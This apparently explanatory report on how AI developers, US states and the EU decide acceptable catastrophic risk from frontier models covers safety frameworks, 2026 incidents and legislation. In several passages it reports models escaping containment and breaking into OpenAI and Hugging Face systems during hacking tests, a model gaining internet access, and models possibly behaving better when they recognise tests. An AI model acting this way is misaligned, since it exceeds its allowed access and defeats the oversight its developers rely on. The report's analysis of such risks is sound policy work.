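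One such goal was to find more ways around the filters that stop Claude from helping with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic already paid outsiders who found weaknesses in its filters, and it wanted an internal method that matched their combined efforts by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it built an automated system, compared its results with those of outside testers on biological weapons, and marked the goal as complete in October 2026. The goal was specific enough for others to argue about, but Anthropic set it, ran the comparison and graded the result.

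### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI systems that improve AI. It sets two capability thresholds in each area. A model rated High could make existing routes to severe harm easier, so OpenAI must put safeguards in place before releasing it. A model rated Critical could open new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI must also have safeguards in place while developing it.

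OpenAI employees run the tests, and the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviews the results and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership decides and does not have to follow the recommendation. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse leadership's decisions. Changes to the framework go through the same steps. The process resembles Anthropic's but has no counterpart to the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

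OpenAI (2023) called the first version of its framework a "living document". Under that version, a model's power to persuade people could have been a reason not to release the model. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the company rewrote the framework in April 2025 and dropped mass manipulation from the risks it tracks. OpenAI said it would address that danger through its usage rules and by monitoring how people used its models.

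OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also said the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the overall danger had changed, announce the adjustment and conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) linked the change to growing pressure on developers to release models quickly. The conditions offer some protection, but OpenAI would decide whether it had met them.

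*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, found that the new version also improved on the old one by linking tests to safeguards more sensibly and taking the risk of misaligned models inside the company more seriously. But the reviewer objected that OpenAI did not say how confident it had to be that its safeguards worked, and so had not committed itself to much.

### Why the two standards are hard to compare

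A developer's claim that a model has acceptable risk means little unless other people know what the developer was trying to rule out. Anthropic and OpenAI define the most important dangers differently:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Harms covered | Threats to human existence or global stability, with no figure attached | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
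| Hacking | No threshold | High and Critical thresholds |
| Top threshold for AI research | AI progress doubles, probably because of automated research, or models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost | For several months, a generation of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, or a model outperforms human research scientists |

If AI research began to advance three times as fast, it would probably cross Anthropic's threshold but might not cross OpenAI's. This comparison is rough because the companies measure from different baselines.

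Anthropic's threshold has been difficult to define. The company defines a doubling as two years of normal progress in one year. If models normally improved ninefold each year, a doubling would be an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). But if progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI tools, and the tools kept it at ninefold, they would also have doubled the pace, because two years of tripling make a ninefold improvement. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that this second case would not cross the threshold, because it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement and steady progress would not be a sign of that.

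OpenAI itself has two definitions of "severe" risk, one for its lawyers and another for its safety committee. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document published to meet the company's legal duties in California and the EU, counts a single incident as a systemic risk if it could kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The difference is defensible. The company says its original framework may use different definitions because it reflects OpenAI's own approach and can go beyond current law.

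Anthropic warns that developers may have very different ideas of what good risk assessment is. Two companies could therefore both report low risk after meeting very different standards.

### What the companies did in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations rather than the general public because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. This was one of the company's best-known decisions to hold back a model, but it did not depend on the thresholds in its written policy. The policy had no threshold for hacking, so the restriction seems to have come from executives' judgement. They were more cautious than the policy required, but its thresholds would not have prevented them from releasing the model to everyone.

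In a more alarming case over the summer, OpenAI's models got around controls meant to isolate them during internal tests of hacking ability. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards so that the tests would show the full danger. The models broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges the incident and says nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face. Some employees had reportedly raised safety concerns beforehand. If so, the company knew about a danger but did not deal with it in time.

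OpenAI was also testing a forthcoming model called Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, a conclusion it had come to the night before. On 18 August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources into safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons. According to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (Axios, 2026), the pause lasted two weeks and covered only some reinforcement learning, a form of training in which models learn from rewards.

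On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards and later released the model. A Critical rating therefore still allows release if OpenAI decides its safeguards are good enough, which is another judgement about acceptable risk.

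Containment failed again on 20 September, when a research model gained limited internet access from a restricted training environment (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, 2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. During the pause, it proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says these documents should ideally be safety cases. OpenAI admits it cannot yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

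OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the new procedures. Frontier models now train without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also reviews a model before letting employees use it, and again before release.

The pauses are evidence that OpenAI will give up some training time for safety. However, they followed failures that its earlier controls should have prevented, and the company itself decided when it was safe to resume.

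### What a reviewer and employees thought

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that misaligned models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The argument rested on eight claims, including that Anthropic's models probably did not have strong hidden abilities and that the company's safeguards would probably stop several kinds of attempted harm. The report also listed ways the argument could be wrong. For example, models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believed, and behave better during them.

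METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this argument in October in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Its best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

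A low risk that depends on limited abilities may not last, because each new model is likely to be more capable. METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public report, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than readers of that report would conclude. In Anthropic's defence, it gave a critic access to unflattering evidence and left the critic free to publish its conclusions.

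On 24 November, Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many people at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Internal tests had shown that some of these models, which were far more powerful than the public ones, were hard to contain or control. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

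OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model inside the company would not make it safe. This is reasonable, since a misaligned model could sabotage research or escape even if it were never released. A decision about public release therefore comes too late to prevent some dangers.

Six days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment, and that no security incident had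 prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's written promises did not clearly require the delay, so it is some evidence that the company will do more than it has committed to.

### Should companies judge risks that other people bear?

Developers have some advantages in deciding how safe a model must be. They know more than anyone else about what it can do, and they can act fast. OpenAI published its concern about Astra within a day of forming it, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took seven years after the Three Mile Island accident to adopt its safety goals. A company can also adopt a precaution before legislators agree that it is necessary.

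Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a careful developer can improve the whole industry through a "Race to the Top". When new recruits tell him they chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and the media can have a similar effect. Legislators borrowed from voluntary frameworks, which gives some support to his view that a developer that acts first can raise standards elsewhere.

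But Amodei concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the field. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, considers this a poor trade-off. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race towards more powerful AI as well as towards better safety, and that even its best practices are "woefully inadequate". Job candidates may also praise a safety practice because they think it will help them get hired at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much recruits care about it.

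A company also has a financial reason to accept more risk than the public would. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion expects to earn $20 billion from a new model, but the model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The average damage is $50 billion, far more than the earnings. However, shareholders cannot lose more than the company is worth, so their average loss is at most $10 billion. They would gain on average from releasing the model, while everyone else would lose far more. Honest executives might refuse to release it, but the rest of society would have to rely on their restraint.

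Developers' past decisions may have been right despite this conflict of interest. Anthropic has given up revenue and time, according to Amodei, and OpenAI interrupted its training. But competition gives both companies a reason to relax their rules just when caution would set them back most, and both have written exceptions for that situation.

The developers want governments to take over part of the decision. Anthropic's policy says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Leaders of other large AI companies soon supported a slowdown, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). The following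 month, OpenAI urged governments to strengthen public testing bodies and to help developers coordinate a slower pace.

In his November essay, Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and outside evaluators working inside AI companies with access similar to that of employees. It would also limit how fast companies could develop frontier models and use new models to build better ones. Anthropic has started to do some of this voluntarily. It will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. He wants legislation because a company that waited three months alone could fall behind rivals that did not wait.

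Companies that ask for regulation may still try to shape it in their favour, and Amodei says critics have accused Anthropic of doing so. Some of his requests would make that harder. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and he opposes any rule that would protect a company from lawsuits merely because it complied with AI legislation. He has also ruled out stopping or pausing AI development altogether, which he calls "infeasible and undesirable". Whether a pause is feasible depends largely on what other companies and countries would do. But a chief executive has no special authority to decide whether one is desirable, because that depends on how much risk people will accept in return for AI's benefits.

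## States legislate: California, New York and Illinois

By the time Amodei asked Congress to regulate frontier models, three states had passed their own laws. In 2024, California was the first to try, with a bill that would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a milder law, which requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework but lets them decide how much risk it allows. New York and Illinois have since taken much the same approach.

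### What California's first bill would have required

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote the 2024 bill, SB 1047, and both houses passed it at the end of August. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million, and it also covered expensive modifications of those models. A state agency would have updated the computation threshold every year from 2027.

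The bill addressed "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and serious crimes by a model acting with little human oversight also counted if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

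Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, write a detailed safety plan and be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown". This meant stopping the training and every copy of the model the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded and were running themselves. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause a critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent one. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model or used it commercially.

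Developers would also have had to get a yearly outside audit, have a senior executive sign a compliance statement, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Companies that rented out very large amounts of computing power would have had to check who their customers were and be able to shut down the computing those customers used.

The legislature did not say in the bill how large a risk had to be before it was "unreasonable". Each developer would have judged this first, but the state's attorney general could have sued, and the courts would have had the final say. They would have considered how good the developer's safety plan was, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with industry norms, as shown by the plans of developers of similarly powerful models.

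A violation of the law that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have brought a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. If that computing power cost $1 billion, the maximum penalties would have been $100 million and $300 million. The attorney general could also have sought damages or a court order against the developer.

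The bill would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with five appointed by the governor and four by the legislature's leaders. Members would have been barred from having a financial interest in the companies they regulated. The board would have had to approve changes to the definition of a covered model, but it would not have decided which models were safe enough to release.

### The lobbying and the veto

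Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, and more than 130 start-up founders warned that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech". Meta, OpenAI, the US Chamber of Commerce and Nancy Pelosi, a Democratic congresswoman from San Francisco, also opposed it.

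The bill's supporters included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported on a letter supporting the bill from current and former employees of leading developers, who thought their companies could feasibly test for severe harms and guard against them. The industry was therefore divided, though most of its lobbyists opposed the bill. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* found that every major AI company was either lobbying against it or belonged to an organisation that was.

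Anthropic belonged to such an organisation but came to view the bill more favourably. After Wiener amended it in response to industry comments, the company wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", Pluribus News reported.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and said the state might have to act alone if Congress did not. His main objection was that the bill selected models by size and cost. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, he argued, so the bill could give people a "false sense of security". He also objected that it took no account of whether a company was using its model in a risky setting, and that it was not based on enough evidence about where AI was heading.

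The first objection has some merit, since computation is a poor guide to danger. But extending the bill to small models would have burdened the start-ups that were complaining about it. The objection about risky uses is weaker. The bill would have applied the same rules to a covered model whether it wrote poems or ran a power station, but those rules concerned only catastrophic harms, which a general-purpose model might cause whatever use its developer intended.

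In a statement from his office, Senator Wiener replied that voluntary commitments from the industry "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". He added that the veto left companies that are building an extremely powerful technology with no binding restrictions from American policymakers.

### The governor asks experts

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that three experts would help California develop rules for AI. They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute. The group published a draft of its report in March 2025 and the final version in June.

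*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended an approach it called "trust but verify", under which governments would use what companies know about their own products but give outsiders ways to check it. Companies would publish more about their safety practices and tell the state when something went wrong. Outside researchers would have legal protection when they tested models, and employees could report dangers without being punished. The report did not endorse any bill.

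The group drew on the history of tobacco and oil, where companies had evidence that their products caused harm and misrepresented it while governments were deciding what to do. Some commenters on the draft thought the comparison unfair because AI developers already publish safety reports and frameworks. Bommasani and colleagues argued that a government should not have to depend on a company's good intentions to learn about a danger. They did not claim that AI companies had the same motives as tobacco and oil companies.

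The group received just over 60 submissions, the vast majority from academics, businesses and non-profits, including campaign groups. The governor's office was generous to say, in *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (California Governor's Office, 2025), that the report "incorporated robust public participation". The feedback did lead to changes, including stronger criticism of rules based only on computation and a discussion of whether compulsory disclosure might violate companies' right to free speech. But the group had asked mainly for expert comment on a technical document, and nobody asked a cross-section of Californians how much risk they would accept.

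The report cites a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians, in which 48 per cent were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38 per cent were optimistic or excited. Such feelings are a poor basis for a safety limit, because a person can be excited about AI and still want strict rules, just as people who enjoy flying want safe aircraft.

### What SB 53 requires

Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, followed much of the report's advice, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. The main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliated companies. The copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online archive of AI legislation, sets out what they must do:

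- They must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including security against theft, the use of outside assessors, and risks from models that the company uses only internally.
- When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and explain how far outsiders took part.
- They must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company. They can choose the schedule if they do not want to report every three months.
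- They must give safety staff a way to raise concerns anonymously and tell them every month what the company is doing about them.

Some duties also apply to smaller companies that train frontier models. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and they must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. They may not punish safety staff who report a substantial danger or a breach of the law to the authorities or to a manager who can deal with it. This protection is narrower than the one in SB 1047, which would have covered all employees and many contractors.

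The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. An earlier draft set the number of victims at 100, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, and no scientific discovery explains the change.

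The definition of an incident is narrow. A developer that loses control of a model generally has to report it only if somebody dies or is injured. The developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. So it is unclear whether a company would have to report an incident like OpenAI's at Hugging Face, which is not known to have injured anyone.

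Only the attorney general can seek a penalty, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation. That is 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue for the smallest company subject to the main duties, and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Anthropic. Companies may worry more about bad publicity or an employee's complaint.

SB 53 also selects models by computation, a feature Newsom had criticised in SB 1047. Its revenue test goes against the advice of the governor's experts, who warned that small companies can build dangerous models. A start-up with a frontier model and $400 million in revenue would not need a safety framework. The legislature acknowledged in the law that it might need to deal with smaller companies later. Leaving them out matters less than it would have under SB 1047, because SB 53 demands less of the companies it covers, but their models could still be dangerous.

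### The developer still chooses the risk

California's legislature used the figures of 50 people and $1 billion to specify how severe a harm must be, but left the question of likelihood to developers. SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe the thresholds the company uses to identify dangerous capabilities and how it responds when a model reaches them. The law does not set those thresholds or let the state reject them.

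Ruth, the invented adviser, would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a poisoning that killed 1,000 people, for the sake of new medicines. Under SB 1047, her company might have had to persuade a judge that this risk was reasonable. Under SB 53, it could release the model as long as it followed its own framework, told the truth about the danger and published the required summaries. It would not have to state the 1 in 10,000 figure, because the law does not require frameworks to contain probabilities.

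A company can also change its framework. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but nobody has to approve those reasons. California could penalise a developer for breaking a promise to pause, but not if the developer had first deleted the promise and explained why. The risk of a penalty also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, since precise commitments are easier to break and easier for the attorney general to enforce.

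There is still a good case for the law. Wiener complained in 2024 that nobody could enforce the industry's voluntary commitments. Now the state can, though the companies choose what to commit to. A regulator setting its own limits on catastrophic risk would also struggle to estimate the risks. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The information companies disclose might also help a later legislature write a stricter law. Until then, no public official in California has the power under SB 53 to decide that a model is too dangerous to release.

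The law also bars California's cities and counties from making their own rules about how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so Berkeley could not regulate these risks the way Cambridge regulated the risks of genetic research in 1977.

### New York and Illinois follow

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and she signed it that December only after lawmakers agreed to amend it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, brought the law much closer to California's, partly by using revenue to decide which developers have the heaviest duties.

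The final law also drops the independent audits and whistleblower protections of earlier versions and lowers the fines, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes the loss of the audits to months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced. The law had a democratic mandate because elected lawmakers approved it, but New Yorkers had little chance to follow the negotiations.

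New York went further than California by giving its Department of Financial Services, which already regulates banks and insurers, broad authority to make rules under the Act. Large developers will help pay for oversight. With this money and authority, the department could gradually require more of companies than the legislature spelled out, although it would have to stay within the Act.

Illinois restored the audits in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the legislature passed almost unanimously with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. He said Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026).

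The three laws compare as follows:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
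| Independent audits | No | No | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes, for safety staff | No | Yes |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Department of Financial Services has enforcement powers | Attorney general |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million |
| Who sets the acceptable level of risk | The developer | The developer | The developer |

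An auditor in Illinois will check whether a company has followed the law and its own framework, and the company will have to publish a redacted version of the report. This should expose some broken promises that California would discover only after an accident or a tip from an employee. However, a company with a lax framework could pass its audit every year, because the auditor cannot require a stricter one.

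It is too early to judge how well the laws work. New York's and Illinois's have not yet taken effect. In California, incident reports and employees' complaints are exempt from the state's public records law, and the state does not have to publish its first anonymised summaries until January 2027. Outsiders can therefore read companies' promises but have little evidence about whether companies keep them.

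### Attempts to displace state laws

The US Constitution allows valid federal law to override state law, which lawyers call preemption. In 2025, President Donald Trump's allies in Congress tried to include a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a large spending bill. The moratorium did not become law, and in December Trump issued an executive order instead.

The order directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws that were more than "minimally burdensome", and told the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered a problem. It also threatened to withhold some federal grants, including broadband money, from states with AI laws. The order could not repeal any state law, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act later the same month.

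By June 2026, there was no sign that the White House had sued a state over an AI law or withheld any money, according to Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*. State legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and some of the sponsors were Republicans. In August, KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) still described a federal challenge as a possibility. The order may have influenced what states put in their laws, but it did not stop them from legislating.

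Trump's case for preemption is that varied state rules would hinder an industry that is driving the economy and competing with China. Lawyers also see a problem for their clients. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork" of state requirements. The argument is stronger for AI laws in general, which cover everything from children's chatbots to hiring software, than for laws on frontier models. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* found that the three frontier laws have nearly identical definitions, requirements and means of enforcement. A developer that hired an auditor and reported incidents by the shortest deadline would meet much of what all three require.

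OpenAI has endorsed this approach as "reverse federalism", in which similar state laws become the basis of a national standard. Its support makes sense because these laws let it keep setting its own limits on risk. But it also accepted Illinois's audits, which neither of the earlier laws required.

If state laws do become a national standard, they raise a more serious problem for democracy. Developers seldom build one model for California and another for Ohio, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many of them to follow the strictest common standard wherever they are. People in Ohio could then live under rules made by California legislators they cannot vote out. Without those rules, though, company executives, whom Ohioans don't elect either, would set the limits, and a catastrophe caused by a Californian model could kill people in Ohio.

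The more directly a state decides how much risk is acceptable, the harder it is to justify deciding for the whole country. SB 53 places little burden on people in Ohio and gives them information about a danger they share. SB 1047 could have affected them far more, because a California court might have kept a model off the market when people elsewhere wanted its benefits and would have accepted its risks.

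Congress could solve this problem by setting a national standard, but the 2025 moratorium would have suspended state laws without replacing them. In June 2026, a House Republican and a House Democrat proposed a draft bill. It would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks and, in exchange, barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Important members of both parties attacked it.

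In September, 26 state attorneys general from both parties asked Congress for federal oversight of safety testing, led by experts, and for the people making critical safety decisions to be free from pressure to maximise profit. They also asked Congress to let the states keep overseeing the industry. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026) summarises their letter, which cited the Hugging Face incident.

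## The European Union delegates: the code of practice and technical standards

The European Union has a single AI law for its whole market, while the US Congress has yet to pass one. The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and ministers from the member states adopted it that May. Few AI safety rules have a stronger democratic mandate. But the legislators left the hardest judgements about acceptable risk to AI companies, independent experts, private standards bodies and the European Commission, the EU's executive.

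### What the legislators left open

The legislators settled some questions themselves. They banned a few uses of AI, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment. They also listed the uses that count as "high-risk", including screening job applications and helping decide who gets a loan. Voters can hold them responsible for those choices.

The Act is much less specific about how safe the permitted systems must be. Companies that build high-risk systems must reduce the dangers until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The legislators did not specify who should make this judgement or how much risk is acceptable.

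A separate chapter covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". This is a risk, specific to the most capable models, that could significantly affect the EU market because of the models' reach or because of harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Developers must assess and reduce such risks, but again the Act sets no limit, so it contains no figure that would settle the argument between Ruth and Omar, the invented advisers.

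Since 1985, EU legislators have usually written only "essential requirements" for products and left the technical details to standards bodies, as the European Commission explained in a February 2026 reply to a complaint about AI standards. This works well when the requirement is clear. For example, if toys must not poison children, chemists can work out how to test the paint. But with AI, the people who fill in the details also have to decide what the requirement means.

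### Who wrote the code of practice

A code of practice contains the details for general-purpose models. The Commission appointed the experts who led the drafting, and in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu they described themselves as independent, with experience in industry, academia and policymaking. Nine of them led the work on the safety chapter, including Yoshua Bengio, who had supported California's SB 1047; Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament; and Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the proposal to derive capability thresholds from limits on risk.

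More than 1,000 participants, including developers, academics and campaign groups, contributed to the code, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) invited comments through an online survey, working groups and workshops for providers, the companies that develop the models. The workshops gave those companies an extra chance to influence the text. The drafters had a practical reason to listen to them, since developers know most about how to test their models and the code would achieve little if they refused to sign it. Their expertise and their ability to refuse also gave the companies bargaining power that nobody else had.

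In March 2025, several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected that the third draft of the code made it voluntary to assess some risks to fundamental rights and democracy. Under the final version, published that July, companies must consider such risks but can conclude that their model does not pose them on a systemic scale.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the code. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Developers that do not follow the code must still show that they comply with the Act in some other way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

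### How a company decides that a systemic risk is acceptable

In the safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out a procedure that a company must complete before it puts a model on the market:

1. The company identifies the systemic risks. It must always examine four: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation of people.
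2. It estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. It may use numbers, but a label such as "moderate" is enough.
3. It defines measurable "risk tiers", based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The company also has to justify why using these tiers keeps the risk acceptable.
4. It compares the model with the tiers and leaves a safety margin, for example because its tests may have underestimated the model.
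5. It goes ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and if necessary restrict the model or withdraw it.

The code of practice (Samwald et al.) requires companies to have risk tiers, but it does not set the tiers or state how much risk is acceptable. The tiers are much like the capability thresholds that developers were already using.

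Companies have filled this gap in different ways. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, compared developers' 2025 frameworks with the code and found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had explained how it chose its thresholds. Anthropic admitted it was unsure how to choose one. xAI used numbers, requiring its model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry on the company's own test.

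xAI's limit sounds more exact, but a person who asked 100 such questions could still get four answers. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the person could do with those answers, and xAI did not tie the limit to any particular kind of attack.

The code gives officials more power than California's SB 53 does. Signatories must give an unredacted copy of their framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Before releasing a model, they must also send the office a report that explains in detail why the model's risks are acceptable. The framework has to be "state-of-the-art", and following the code is not conclusive evidence that a company has obeyed the law. The AI Office could therefore decide that a company's criteria were too lax.

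EU officials would have no official limit to compare a company's own risk limits with. They could look at what other developers do, but that would not reveal a problem if the whole industry accepted too much risk. They may also have little time. A company must finalise its framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market and hand it over within five working days of finalising it, so officials might first see it about a week before the release. The company does not need their approval to go ahead.

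The public has a smaller role. Companies have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only when this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The code lists surveys and community consultations among the ways to gather information, but companies can choose other methods. Companies must also disclose whether outsiders, including governments, influence the decision to proceed, but a company could comply by stating that they do not.

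### The AI Office begins to enforce the Act

The duties of developers of general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now test models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California.

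The Commission has fewer staff than this power might suggest. Days before enforcement began, the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In November, three campaign groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urged EU leaders to expand the capacity to check developers' claims. In their letter, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they warned that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

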